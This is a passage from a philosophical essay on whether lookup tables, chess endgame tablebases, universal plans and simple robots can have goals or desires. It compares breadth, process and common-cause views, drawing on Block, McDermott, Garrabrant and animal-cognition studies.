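A judge can't see how much a machine has stored, and a short list would cover the questions the judge actually asks. The list becomes enormous only if it must also cover the questions the judge might have asked. Shieber therefore treats the test as a random sample. If a machine could respond sensibly to fewer than half of all possible lines of questioning, its chance of getting three-quarters of a random sample right would be at most about 1 in 500 for a sample of 100, and about 1 in 10²⁷ for a sample of 1,000. Good results on a random sample are strong evidence that the machine could also have handled many questions it wasn't asked. If its storage is limited, they are also evidence about its internal processing. A judge who keeps to topics the programmers foresaw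 gets no such evidence, which is why Shieber distrusts rehearsed demonstrations.

How much the table's size matters depends on whether breadth is supposed to be enough for desire or only good evidence of it. If the right dispositions are enough, a table with those dispositions would have desires even if it were too large to fit in the universe. If breadth is only evidence, size matters because no machine of a possible size could have a person's breadth by storing every response. Stored responses are therefore not a serious alternative to desire as an explanation of a person's behaviour.

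### Ruling out a smaller table

Real systems face fewer situations than Block's machine, and a table for a narrow job can be quite small. Harwood (2025), in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, asks when an observer who knows only a program's length can be sure that the program isn't a table. A table must contain every answer it gives, while a program that works out its answers stays the same length however many questions people ask it.

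Harwood counts a program as a lookup table if it stores some representation of each input and output and searches through them. A table of *N* pairs has 2*N* entries. It may use a code that gives shorter codewords to entries that appear often, provided that the machine can tell where each codeword ends. A standard theorem, the Kraft–McMillan inequality, limits how many short codewords such a code can have. Harwood uses it to show that the best length for an entry that appears *n* times is log₂(2*N*/*n*) bits. If all the entries are different, the table needs at least

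2*N* log₂(2*N*) bits.

Four pairs have eight entries of 3 bits each, or 24 bits. Harwood's own example is a program 10,000 bits long that seems to add a thousand zeros to the end of whatever it receives. A table of 501 pairs needs at least 9,989 bits and could just fit, but a table of 502 pairs needs at least 10,011. So after 502 correct answers, the program can't be a table.

A table needs less storage when its responses repeat. The list robot has eight different inputs but only four different responses, since it uses door A four times and door B twice. Its sixteen entries need at least 54 bits, compared with 64 if all sixteen were different. Harwood therefore advises testers to choose questions that should have different answers. To rule out a table in a language model, testers would have to ask far more than 502 such questions, because the model can store so much.

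The result depends on what counts as a table. One commenter pointed out that a program could avoid storing the questions by calculating where to look from each question. The list robot could do this by reading its three doors as a binary number from 0 to 7 and keeping the eight responses in that order. Harwood agreed that the number of different outputs is a better guide if the aim is to rule out any use of tables. Another program might divide a whole number by ten, keep the remainder and look up the remainder's square in a list of ten. Harwood counts this as working out the answer, since it succeeds with every whole number, but part of it is a table. A program that passes 502 tests might also be computing something else that gives the same answers on those tests.

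A finite table also needs something to do when a situation is not on the list. The list robot waits. Now imagine a series of ever larger houses, each containing the one before, and a table that lists what to do for various errands, starting points and histories. In each house, add up the table's chances of success over every combination of errand and starting point. Its rows mention only a finite number of combinations, say *M*. The table can succeed at most *M* times on these, and on all the others it just repeats its default action. Therefore

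total for the table ≤ *M* + total for always taking the default action.

*M* doesn't change as the houses grow, so the table's total eventually grows no faster than the total of a machine that only waits. If a robot's total outgrows that of every machine that repeats a single action, the robot can't be running on a finite table alone.

This proof concerns an endless series of houses, but for any one finite house, some finite table does nearly as well as possible. The proof also implies very little about what a successful robot does instead of using a table. If the robot is a machine with finitely many internal states that reads its situation one symbol at a time, the proof implies only that at least two loops among those states lead to different actions. A machine can have such loops without planning anything, for example if it turns left when the last symbol is 0 and right when it is 1.

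### Could a table contain a model of the world?

In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues proved that the policy of any agent able to pursue a wide enough range of goals must contain the information needed to predict the results of its actions. They consider a world with finitely many states, in which each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. They define a world model as a set of approximations to those probabilities.

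The agent receives a goal and acts on it. A goal can be a sequence of steps or a choice between sequences, and its depth is the number of steps in the longest one. Suppose that for every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Then an observer can work out each probability *P* from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

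For a probability of 70 per cent, a depth of 101 and a δ of 0.1, that is about 7 percentage points.

The method is to make the agent bet. Suppose a kitchen door sticks, only 70 per cent of pushes open it, and it swings shut each time it opens. An observer gives a robot a goal that involves turning left or right and then pushing the door ten times. The robot achieves the goal if it turns left and the door opens at most *r* times, or if it turns right and the door opens more than *r* times. An ideal robot turns right when *r* is 6 or less and left when *r* is 7 or more. The observer can infer the 70 per cent from the switch at 7 out of 10, without looking inside the robot.

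In a simulated world with twenty states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered the probabilities from agents with a low average error, even when the agents failed completely at some goals. They also proved that an agent needs no world model if it only has to bring about the right result at the next step.

The main theorem also holds for tables, because it doesn't depend on how the agent produces its choices, but it does not apply to the list robot, which has only one errand. If a table had rows for enough goals, an observer could extract the same probabilities from the rows. For the door, eleven rows would be enough, one for each value of *r* from 0 to 10. The 70 per cent would exist only as a pattern in the rows, and no part of the machine would use it to decide what to do. Richens and colleagues accept this limit. Their theorem establishes that the policy contains a world model,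 "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)".

A table that fully met their condition would be vast. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, notes that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. By his formula, the number of depth-two goals in a world with just five states and two actions is more than 315,000 digits long. But he also shows that the observer can recover the model from far fewer goals, using only those with at most two alternatives.

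Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that sometimes act at random and to worlds that the agent can't fully observe. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, prove a related result for partly hidden worlds in which the agent can start again. In Cifuentes's version, an agent can do as well as possible at the goals in the proof by making one informed choice at the start and then moving at random. The agent still counts as containing a world model, though hardly anyone would call its random moves carrying out a plan.

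### Between a table and a planner

There are many possibilities between storing every response and searching through predicted results. *What environment properties select agents for world modeling* describes a spectrum that runs from "glorified look-up tables" to idealized agents that adapt their policy to the world from moment to moment. Humans fall in between because they combine deliberate calculation with instincts and rules of thumb. The essay places advanced language models between the tables and humans, because these models can improve at a task after seeing a few examples.

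A third robot in the house with three doors would fall between the other two. It has no map and no table of situations, only directions to the kitchen table through each door and a rule to take the first open door in the order A, B, C, or wait if none is open. In all eight situations it does exactly what the other two robots do. With three hundred doors it would need three hundred sets of directions, while the list robot would need 2 × 10⁹⁰ rows. An observer who knew how little memory it had could prove, after enough trials, that it was not using a table of situations. But it never compares routes or predicts where one will lead. If builders knocked down a wall and made C the shortest way to the cup, the map robot would switch to C as soon as someone corrected its map, while the third robot would go on using A whenever A was open.

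## If the planning was done in advance and stored, is the goal still there?

Chess players already use lookup tables that play perfectly. An endgame tablebase covers every position with only a few pieces left and gives the best move in each, or the information needed to find it. Unlike Block's machine, which nobody could build, tablebases are available to anyone online. A tablebase's task is also harder than the list robot's, because an opponent is working against it.

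### A table that beats every defence

In one simple chess ending, White has a king and a rook, and Black has only a king. White wins by checkmate, an attack that the black king cannot escape. Three pieces can stand on different squares in 64 × 63 × 62 = 249,984 ways, and either player may be about to move, so there are just under half a million cases, some of which are illegal.

A program fills in the table by retrograde analysis, working backwards from finished games. It first lists every checkmate, then goes back one half-move (a move by one player) per round. If White is to move, the program adds a position to the list as soon as one move leads to a position already on it, and stores that move. If Black is to move, the program adds the position only when every legal move leads to a listed position, because Black would otherwise choose a move that escapes. The rows below are a tiny part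 of the finished table. The letters a to h stand for the board's columns, and the numbers 1 to 8 for its rows.

| Round | White king | White rook | Black king | To move | Why the position is listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | c6 | h8 | c8 | Black | checkmate |
| 0 | b6 | h8 | b8 | Black | checkmate |
| 1 | c6 | h7 | c8 | White | rook to h8 mates |
| 1 | b6 | h7 | b8 | White | rook to h8 mates |
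| 2 | b6 | h7 | a8 | Black | the only legal move is to b8 |
| 3 | c6 | h7 | a8 | White | king to b6 |
| 4 | c6 | h7 | b8 | Black | the only legal moves are to a8 and c8 |

Suppose a game reaches the position in the last row. If the black king goes to c8, the table lists rook to h8, which is checkmate. If the king goes to a8 instead, the same rook move would let it escape to a7, so the stored move is White's king to b6. Black then has to go to b8, and the rook mates on h8. Rook to b7 looks strong when the black king is on a8, but it would leave Black with no legal move without being in check, which is a draw. A spectator might say that White saw what Black was up to, but during the game the program only finds a row and reads a move.

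*Compressed Game Solving* (2024) describes the method in terms of sets. Let *W*ᵢ be the positions in which the player to move can force a win within *i* half-moves, and *L*ᵢ those in which that player must lose within *i*. Then

*W*ᵢ₊₁ = *W*₀ ∪ {positions from which some move leads into *L*ᵢ}

*L*ᵢ₊₁ = *L*₀ ∪ {unfinished positions from which every move leads into *W*ᵢ}.

In chess *W*₀ is empty, because the player who gives checkmate is never next to move. The word "unfinished" excludes positions like the one with the rook on b7, where "every move loses" is true only because there are no moves. The program stops when a round adds nothing new, and any remaining legal positions are draws.

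*Computer-Assisted Proving of Combinatorial Conjectures Over Finite Domains* (2018) discusses a table for this ending that assigns a move to each position. Many tablebases store a number instead, such as the number of moves left until mate. A program using one of these tries each legal move, looks up the number for the resulting position and picks the best, so it looks one half-move ahead. A programmer could remove even that step, without changing how White plays, by comparing the moves in every position once and storing the best one.

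Tables for bigger endings take up a lot of space. Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man finished the complete set for seven pieces in 2018. It covers 423,836,835,667,331 positions in 18.4 terabytes, according to revoof's *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete* on the chess site Lichess. In one position the defender can hold out for 1,034 half-moves before White makes a winning capture.

In February 2026, Lichess announced in *Op1* a partial set of eight-piece chess endgame tables that fills about 69 terabytes. It covers positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same column, so that neither can reach the far end without a capture. These are only 1.3 per cent of the 3.8 × 10¹⁶ legal eight-piece positions, but they include about half of the eight-piece endings that occur in practice. In May 2026, de Man, writing as syzygy in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, estimated that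 a full set would need 1,500 to 2,000 terabytes. He came to think generating it was "quite doable", but wondered who would store it.

Chess starts with 32 pieces, too many for a complete table, so chess programs have to combine tables with search. *Learning to Play* (2026) attributes much of the strength of Chinook, a world champion checkers program, to its database of eight-piece endings. Deep Blue, the chess machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a similar database for endings with five pieces and some with six. If we accept that such a program tries to win while it searches, it would be odd to say that it stops trying when a capture brings the game within its tables and its play becomes perfect.

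### Planning for everything a baby might do

Roboticists argued about stored plans in the late 1980s. An ordinary planner works out a series of actions and has to plan again if something unexpected happens while the robot is carrying them out. Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposed that a planner should prepare for every situation beforehand. This universal plan would contain all the ordinary plans, and events would determine which part the robot carried out. In his example, a baby sometimes knocks down or moves the blocks that a robot is stacking. Whatever the baby does, the robot finds the new arrangement in its plan and continues from there.

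Ginsberg (1989), in *Universal Planning*, replied that such plans would usually be far too large. He defined a universal plan as any function from possible situations to actions that the robot can perform at once, which rules out an entry that tells it to stop and think. A robot with *n* yes-or-no sensors can face 2ⁿ situations. If it has a single action, which it either performs or doesn't, there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible plans. Ginsberg compared this with the number of circuits that might store them. A gate is a simple component with two inputs and one output, and *g* gates can make at most

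16^*g* × (*g* + *n*)^(2*g* + 1)

different circuits. For twenty sensors and a thousand gates, that comes to fewer than 2²⁴⁰⁰⁰ circuits, but there are 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ plans. Almost none of the plans would fit, and Ginsberg concluded that the number of gates needed generally grows on the order of 2ⁿ.

He also doubted that anyone could prepare for the baby by listing arrangements of blocks. If the baby kept moving the first block while he fetched the second, he might try to carry both at once, or lock the baby in the bathroom. His choice would depend on where the baby was and even whose it was.

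Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, objected that Ginsberg had counted arbitrary functions, whereas real tasks have structure that a small circuit can exploit. The same counting argument would prove that vision is impossible, since the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Ginsberg's own example was to stack nine blocks so that they spell "fruitcake", a task with more than 9! = 362,880 situations. In one day, Chapman wrote a program that copies any stack of labelled blocks. He showed it working with 45 blocks, which have about 10⁵⁶ possible arrangements, and its central circuit had only 152 gates. (He called the program Blockhead, but it is not Ned Block's machine.)

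Chapman's program keeps track of a few places in the scene with movable markers. It puts one marker on the block to copy next, another on a block with the same letter, and a third at the top of whatever is piled on the matching block. The program moves the top block to the table and repeats this until the block it needs is clear. It never records what else is in the pile, so it can treat a vast number of piles in the same way.

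Ginsberg had warned that special sensors can hide the planning, such as one that reports how much of "fruitcake" a robot has already built. Chapman's markers are more general than such a sensor, though he admitted that his program took the blocks' positions directly from the simulation instead of seeing them. Like the robot with only a set of directions for each door, the program varies its actions without using a table of situations or predicting anything.

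Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, compared stored reactions to a cache, where a computer keeps results so that it doesn't have to work them out again. The robot uses more memory and responds faster. He later argued in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size* (1994) that plans with variables, which can stand for whichever block is relevant, grow only as *N*³ for *N* blocks, while the number of arrangements grows roughly as *N*ᴺ. There are limits to this kind of saving. Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström (2000), in *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, proved that universal plans which are both small and fast can't be complete in general, unless a widely believed assumption in complexity theory is false. (A complete plan is roughly one that reaches the goal whenever the goal can be reached.)

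In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989), Ginsberg distinguished plans that cover every situation from caches that cover only some and mainly store the results of earlier planning. He did not object to preparing for all the reasonably likely events, but he thought the robot must then either plan again when something else happens or remain "permanently limited by design decisions". A robot that can plan again must still store the goal, because its planner needs it, while a robot with only a lookup table may contain nothing that specifies the goal.

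### Turning Aunt Bertha into a table

McDermott's argument suggests that the goal remains even if someone discards the planner and keeps only its results. He holds that an intelligent program that will run for only an hour can become a table without losing any of its mental states. He assumes that a program could accurately model Aunt Bertha's mind, leaving aside whether it would be conscious. If no program could have beliefs or intentions, he says, Block's table would be unnecessary, because any program that passed the Turing test would already be a counterexample.

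The argument relies on changes that leave a program's behaviour as it was. One of them is loop unrolling. A program that knocks on a door *k* times might look like this:

```
knock(k):
    if k > 0:
        knock once
        knock(k - 1)
```

The unrolled version does three knocks at a time while it can:

```
knock(k):
    if k > 2:
        knock once
        knock once
        knock once
        knock(k - 3)
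    else if k > 0:
        knock once
        knock(k - 1)
```

Both versions knock the same number of times, but the unrolled one checks less often. Compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, make changes like this to make programs run faster. If *k* is always 3, the compiler can remove the checks and leave three knocks in a row.

A compiler could treat the map robot in much the same way. Since there are only eight possible readings of the doors, the compiler can write eight branches, each with its own copy of the code that compares routes. In the branch for "A shut, B open, C open", that code always gives the same answer, so the compiler can run it in advance and put "go through B" in its place. Once it has done this in all eight branches, the program no longer uses the map. The compiler can then delete the map, which turns the map robot into the list robot.

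McDermott does the same to Bertha. Her program is a loop that reads a remark, consults and updates a store of beliefs, and replies. The compiler writes a branch for every remark the judge might make first. In each branch it works out Bertha's reply, makes any random choices, and saves the text, its timing and her updated beliefs. Then it does the same for every possible second remark, and so on until the hour runs out in every branch. A last step turns the nested branches into one long list of conditions and replies, which is Block's table. Bertha's belief that her husband is called Herb was originally an entry in the store, but the table has no store, and the belief remains only as the answer "Herb" in a huge number of rows.

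McDermott then asks at what point the program stopped being intelligent. Every version gives the same replies as the one before, and he sees no plausible point at which intelligence was lost. So he concludes that if the original program had mental states, the table has them too. Critics compare the table to someone who can find a square root only by looking it up and so doesn't really understand square roots. McDermott thinks these critics are imagining one part of the computer as a person and attributing that person's ignorance to the whole system.

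He says less about desire. A complete model would include Bertha's long-term goals, hopes and dreams, but he leaves them out because she has put them aside for the hour. The map robot shows how his argument would apply to such goals. Its destination was a single entry before compilation and is now present only in the motor commands of seven rows.

### May people write the table?

Block imagined people writing Bertha's replies, but McDermott doesn't allow this. Having an actor play Bertha from the other end of the line is plainly cheating. Suppose an enormous troupe of actors prepares an answer to every possible next remark, and the computer plays back the one that fits. The judge is still talking to actors, only with a short delay. If the troupe works two or three remarks ahead, the delay grows, but McDermott thinks no length of delay would turn the actors' thoughts into the computer's. The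 full table is what they would produce by working an hour ahead. He therefore classes the table with Block's two-way radio, although Block had distinguished the two.

This rule causes trouble for the rest of McDermott's argument. To find Bertha's reply in each branch, the compiler has to run her program on the judge's remark or do something equivalent. If running the program is enough for a mind, then making the table involves running Bertha's mind through every possible conversation, even though McDermott calls the transformations mindless. Her mind would think up the replies in advance, as the troupe did, and the table would only play them back.

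He could reply that the thoughts are at least Bertha's own, not those of someone pretending to be her. Then whether a table had a mind would depend on its history, even if a table written by an actor and a compiled one matched row for row.

### Does the argument prove too much?

McDermott's question about where intelligence stops resembles the puzzle of the heap. Removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, but someone who keeps removing grains ends up without one. The beginning and the end differ even though there is no sharp boundary between them. In the map robot, we can even say what each step changes. When the compiler has filled in three branches, the robot looks up its response in three situations and works it out in the other five. When all eight are filled in, it works out nothing. Someone who thinks desire requires online means-end computation can say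 the desire disappeared one branch at a time.

The same steps also lead to the less attractive conclusion that a tape recording can have a goal. If the judge has to read from a script, only one remark is possible at each turn, so the compiler can turn Bertha's program into a fixed series of lines with no branches. Few people would think that a tape of Bertha's half of a conversation wanted a cup of tea, even if the tape included her asking for one.

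McDermott could object that the tape behaves like Bertha only while the judge sticks to the script. But the table is limited too, since it behaves like her for only an hour. The table differs from the tape in that it would have replied sensibly if the judge had said something else. If that is why the table has a mind and the tape doesn't, then what matters is the range of remarks a system could have answered sensibly, and it is unclear what the series of harmless steps adds.

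Tables might also arise by chance. McDermott mentions Swampman, an exact double of the philosopher Donald Davidson assembled by random processes in a swamp, and imagines an object containing Bertha's table similarly emerging from the Big Bang. Nearly all such tables would print gibberish, though a few would prove theorems or compose symphonies in the style of Mozart. He thinks most of them would have no mental states, but he won't rule out a mind in one that passes the Turing test, since it could equally be an optimized version of an intelligent program. He thus allows that a table nobody wrote might have a mind, but denies this of a table written by actors, even if the rows are the same. It is hard to see how a theory could justify both positions unless it implies that human authorship takes a mind away.

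Suppose someone had filled in the chess table for king and rook against king by rolling dice and had happened to get every row right. A player using it would win just as many games as one using the computed table. But the program put the white king's move to b6 in the row with the black king on a8 because the move leads to checkmate, while in the dice table it is there by chance. Someone who had checked half of the computed table and found it right could expect the rest to be right as well. If they knew the second table came from dice rolls, a correct first half would give them no grounds to expect this.

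### Whose goal would it be?

This difference suggests that a table's goal lies in the process that produced it. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant proposed something similar in 2019, though about agents in general and not about desire. He conjectured that if a program behaves like an agent, there must be an agent-like architecture in the program itself, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to someone's attention. One possible definition of such an architecture is a model of the world, a goal, and a search for outputs that the model predicts will lead to the goal.

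A giant lookup table is not a direct counterexample to the conjecture, because finding one that behaves like an agent may require an agent-like system. The part about attention deals with a program that prints every possible table. Bertha's table would be somewhere in the output, but someone would still have to pick it out. Garrabrant thought the claim might need to be probabilistic, to allow for lucky dice. He also doubted that anyone could define its terms in a way that made it both true and useful.

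Alex Altair, who led a small team working on the problem in 2024, tried to make it more precise. He wanted to measure how well a policy performs across many environments and to give it a degree of agent structure, from 0 for a table to 1 for an ideal agent. He hoped for a theorem of the form

structure ≥ 1 − ε(*t*, δ, *n*),

where *t* is the length of the trial, δ is the gap between the policy's performance and the ideal, and *n* is the maximum length of its description. The error ε should shrink as trials get longer and performance improves. The limit on length is there to exclude tables. Altair did not yet call this a conjecture, because he still had to define "structure". His version also wouldn't reveal anything about a table's history, since it concerns what is inside short programs that perform well.

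Retrograde analysis fits Garrabrant's description fairly well. It uses the rules of chess as its model and searches backwards from a set of checkmates. But it is hard to believe that the program wants White to win, since it never plays a game and treats both colours alike. Either side can consult a general tablebase, so the wish for White to win has to come from the person who uses it to play White. Guo and de Man presumably wanted the tables to be correct and did not care who won any particular game.

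Even when a designer has the relevant goal, the table doesn't simply share it. Suppose the owner of the list robot wrote its rows because she wanted the cup in the hall, but no longer does. The robot will go on fetching it. If the robot's goal were just her goal, the robot would have lost it when she changed her mind. We could say that the robot has the goal she had when she wrote the rows, but that may only describe why she wrote them that way. The digger wasp raises a similar problem. Garrabrant wanted his notion of an agent-like architecture to include evolution, which in a sense tried out many routines on the wasp's ancestors. But natural selection doesn't want a cricket in a burrow, so the wasp can't have inherited that desire from it.

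A robot could also write its own lookup table. Suppose the map robot fills in its eight rows overnight so that it can set off faster in the morning. As long as it keeps its map and planner and rewrites the rows whenever someone moves the cup, its goal still controls what the rows contain. But if it deletes the map and planner to save space, the rows will keep sending it to the kitchen table after someone moves the cup to the shelf.

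## Must varied means be worked out on the spot?

The robot that deleted its map still uses door B when door A is shut. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether this is enough for it to want the cup, and their answers fall roughly into three groups. On the breadth view, a system has a goal if it would do something suitable in every situation, however it produces that behavior. On the process view, the system must act because it believes that the act will bring about something it wants. On the common-cause view, a single inner state must cause all the different acts that serve the goal, so that changing this state would redirect them all.

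The map robot seems to satisfy all three views, while the list robot satisfies the breadth view at most. We need another robot to show where the process view and the common-cause view differ.

### A table with a goal entry

The errand robot works in the same house, where a cup stands on the kitchen table, a kettle on the stove and a plate on the rack. One cell of its memory, the goal entry, contains the word "cup", "kettle" or "plate", and the owner sets it by pressing a button. The rest of the memory is a table of 3 × 8 = 24 rows, one for each combination of a goal and an arrangement of the doors. The robot reads the goal entry and the doors, finds the row that matches both and runs its commands. Three of the rows look like this:

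| Goal entry | Door A | Door B | Door C | Stored commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | shut | open | open | through B to the table, and back |
| kettle | shut | open | open | through B to the stove, and back |
| plate | shut | open | open | through B to the rack, and back |

The errand robot never traces a route or compares one route with another. But if the owner changes the goal entry from "cup" to "kettle", the robot behaves differently in all seven situations where a door is open. Sending the list robot after the kettle would mean rewriting seven rows. In the map robot, it would take one change, to the destination. If *L* and *T* stand for the two tables, then

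list robot: act = *L*(doors)

errand robot: act = *T*(goal, doors)

map robot: act = search(goal, map, doors).

A robot can therefore have a single state that sets its goal without doing any online means-end computation.

### Is it enough to respond well in every situation?

The natural starting point for the breadth view is Stalnaker's definition of desire as a disposition to act in ways that would succeed if one's beliefs were true. The definition leaves out how the disposition works, for good reason. Parents knew what their children wanted long before anyone had heard of neurons. If wanting required one particular mechanism, brain scientists might discover that nobody had ever wanted anything, which seems absurd.

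The philosopher Michael Dummett made a similar claim about language, in a passage that Block quotes. Dummett wrote that if a Martian or a robot learned to speak a human language, we could credit it with implicit knowledge of the correct theory of meaning "with as much right" as we could a human speaker, even if its internal mechanisms were entirely different.

Daniel Dennett has probably done most to develop this approach. Taking what he calls the intentional stance towards something means assuming that it is rational, working out what it ought to believe and want in its circumstances, and predicting that it will act accordingly. In his view, anything whose widely varied behaviour this strategy reliably predicts really has beliefs and desires. He imagines Martians who can predict from physics alone exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move as he telephones an order for shares. If they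 don't also see that countless other movements would have placed the same order, Dennett says, they have missed a real pattern in the world. The pattern he has in mind is means-variability, and it exists whatever is going on in the stockbroker's head.

One act is not enough to reveal such a pattern. Jonathan Bennett's *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?* (1990) advises students of animal minds to look at whole classes of sensory circumstances, because one-off cases can't be interpreted. Someone who accepts the breadth view could use this advice to deny that the list robot wants anything, since eight situations are very few and its eight rows already predict everything it does. But if only the three doors can change, the map robot has no more breadth than the list robot, so the same verdict would apply to it. Aunt Bertha's table would pass easily, because on the breadth view only the number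 and variety of situations matter, however a system gets from input to output.

It is also unclear on this view what the errand robot wants, because two accounts predict the same movements. The robot may want the cup until its owner presses the button for the kettle, and then want the kettle. Or it may always want to fetch whatever its owner last asked for.

It also seems possible to have a desire without being disposed to act on it. Block recounts Hilary Putnam's example of a community of "super-super-spartans" who feel pain but, as a matter of natural law, have no disposition to show it. We can likewise imagine a man who longs to leave his village but would, in every possible situation, act exactly like someone who was content there. A strict believer in breadth has to deny that such a man is possible.

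A related problem concerns causes. Gilbert Ryle, who analysed the mind in terms of dispositions, thought that dispositions do not cause anything. As Block explains, brittleness for Ryle is merely the fact that a thing breaks easily, not a state that makes it break. If desires are like this, then saying that a woman went to the shop because she wanted milk only fits her trip into a pattern. Donald Davidson objected in 1963 that a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, but not for that reason. The woman may want milk and also want to see a friend who works at the shop, yet go only for the milk. A defender of breadth can reply that she would still have gone if her friend had been away. This reply works in many cases, but it seems to reverse the explanation. We would expect her to go in her friend's absence because her desire for milk caused the trip.

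### A belief about what the act will do

The psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed a stricter condition in 1990 and restated it in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995). Under this condition, we should not explain an animal's action by its mental states without experimental evidence that the action rests on a rational interaction between a desire and an instrumental belief. An instrumental belief is a belief that doing something will cause some result. For example, a rat would press a lever because it wanted food and believed that pressing produced it.

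Heyes and Dickinson's best argument is that explanations in terms of beliefs and desires come too easily. Someone could say that a sunflower turns because it wants light, or that a mimosa folds its leaves because it thinks an animal is about to eat them. They argue that nobody who thinks mental states are real should take such an explanation seriously unless researchers can describe conditions in which it would be wrong. Evolution has fitted animals to their usual surroundings, so even an unthinking response will be useful and look rational there. An experimenter therefore has to change the usual connection between an act and its result and see whether the animal adjusts.

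Heyes and Dickinson give the example of a pigeon that has learned that a small visual signal comes before food, and so pecks at the signal. The experimenter then puts the bird on an omission schedule, in which pecking cancels the food. At first the pigeon keeps pecking and gets nothing. Because food no longer follows the signal, the signal stops attracting the bird and the pecking dies away. But once the bird stops pecking, food follows the signal again, which makes the bird resume pecking. One pigeon went through two full cycles in forty trials, and Heyes and Dickinson say the cycle can often continue indefinitely. A bird that wanted food and understood that pecking cancelled it would stop pecking permanently.

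The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff disagreed, discussing chicks that had to walk away from a food bowl to reach it. The chicks kept walking towards the bowl, but food still came about 30 per cent of the time, which might be enough to sustain a belief that walking towards it works. Heyes and Dickinson answer that this explanation does not fit the pigeon's cycles, because the pigeon returns to pecking when *not* pecking has just brought it food, rather than because of a few lucky successes.

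Allen and Bekoff also argued that no single experiment can refute a claim about an animal's beliefs, because a defender can always revise some background assumption. Heyes and Dickinson accept this and give an example of a misleading test. A researcher might expect thirst to change how hard rats work for sugar water, find no change, and conclude that the rats were not acting on a desire. That conclusion would be wrong, because thirst has this effect only if the rats have previously drunk sugar water while thirsty.

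Researchers also disagree about whether mental states affect behaviour only through reasoning from ends to means. Allen and Bekoff doubted that they do, and mentioned a predator's "search image" of its prey and a bee's "cognitive map". Heyes and Dickinson asked how anyone could know that the map means something to the bee, rather than to the scientist, unless it controls behaviour that is rational given what the map represents. This is a fair challenge about animals, but it concerns evidence, since a behavioural test could fail to reveal a mental state that was really there.

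We can inspect a robot's internal states directly. The list robot has no state that represents the result of its journey, so nothing in it could count as a desire for the cup. The map robot has a destination, and its program predicts that the route through door B leads there, so it has something like both a desire and an instrumental belief. (None of the robots learns, so none would pass an omission test as built. If going through B began to make the cup disappear, they would all keep using B until somebody corrected their memories.) The errand robot's goal entry is clearly something like a desire, but it is harder to say whether the robot has an instrumental belief.

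### How little reasoning is enough?

On Papineau's account in *Human Minds*, the errand robot's rows would count as instrumental beliefs. He describes a simple animal, such as a fish, that feeds only when hungry. Hunger is a drive, a state whose purpose is to make the animal do things that get it a particular outcome, *O*. Suppose the fish is disposed to do *B* in condition *C* when the drive is active, because doing so got its ancestors *O*. Papineau says this disposition represents the fact that *B* in *C* will produce *O*. When the drive, a perception of *C* and the disposition together produce *B*, the fish makes a rudimentary practical inference.

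The errand robot has all the parts, since its goal entry works like the drive, its door sensors supply the perception, and the matching row is the disposition. Papineau explains what a state represents by its biological function, so the robot would qualify only if a builder's purposes can take the place of evolution or learning. If they can, retrieving a row is already a small piece of practical reasoning, and the process view no longer excludes the robot.

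Papineau agrees that such reasoning is very limited. He imagines a primate that shakes apple trees when hungry and throws apples at predators when threatened. If a predator appears and there are no apples on the ground, the animal won't think of shaking a tree. It has the information that shaking produces apples and that apples drive off predators, but it can't combine the two because only hunger triggers the shaking.

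In the late 1980s, Dickinson and Dawson trained hungry rats to press a lever for dry food pellets and to pull a chain for sugar water. Later they made the rats thirsty. The rats favoured the chain only if they had drunk sugar water while thirsty on some other occasion, even far from the apparatus. They had never quenched their thirst by pulling the chain, so this response could not have come from a list of what had worked before.

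Dickinson concluded that the rats combined two facts stored in something like sentences: that pulling the chain brings sugar water and that sugar water quenches thirst. Papineau agrees that they made an inference but explains it more simply. On his account, the rats acquired in training a desire for sugar water as such and a disposition to pull the chain when they had that desire. Drinking sugar water while thirsty then disposed them to desire it whenever they were thirsty. A rat with both dispositions will pull the chain when thirsty.

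A small addition to the errand robot has the same effect. Suppose the owner can also set the goal entry to "tea", and a new row reads "if the goal is tea and the kettle is not in the hall, change the goal to kettle". With only door B open, the robot now goes through B to get the kettle for the tea, although no row pairs tea with door B. It has found a means that nobody stored for that end, by doing two lookups in sequence. It is hard to say whether this is online means-end computation, because the robot doesn't predict or compare anything, but it also didn't retrieve the whole answer.

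Papineau had hoped to find a kind of means-end reasoning that only humans have. *The Evolution of Means-End Cognition* (Papineau 2001) suggested that humans can learn a new means by watching, whereas other animals must have used it themselves or have ancestors who did. *Human Minds* illustrates the idea with an anecdote about monkeys at a research station in Puerto Rico. They enjoyed the coconuts that their trainers burst open in a camp fire, but most of them never learned to put one in the fire themselves. But Papineau then came across experiments in which Japanese quail copied another quail's way of working a treadle only if they had seen it get food for doing so and had been hungry while they watched. He called his search for a special human ability an interesting failure.

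The process view faces his difficulty too, because it has to say how much reasoning a desire requires. If a drive and a disposition are enough, fish have desires, and perhaps the errand robot does too. If the agent must be able to combine any belief with any other, probably few animals want anything. In *Making sense of animals*, Hurley defends a position between these extremes. She argues that animals can occupy "islands of practical rationality", with reasons for acting that apply only in particular contexts. They must be able to make mistakes, and their reasons must form some sort of connected whole, but they don't need to be able to reason about everything. On this view, three errands in one house might not be too few for the errand robot to have desires, but its separate rows are probably not connected in the right way.

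### One state behind many acts

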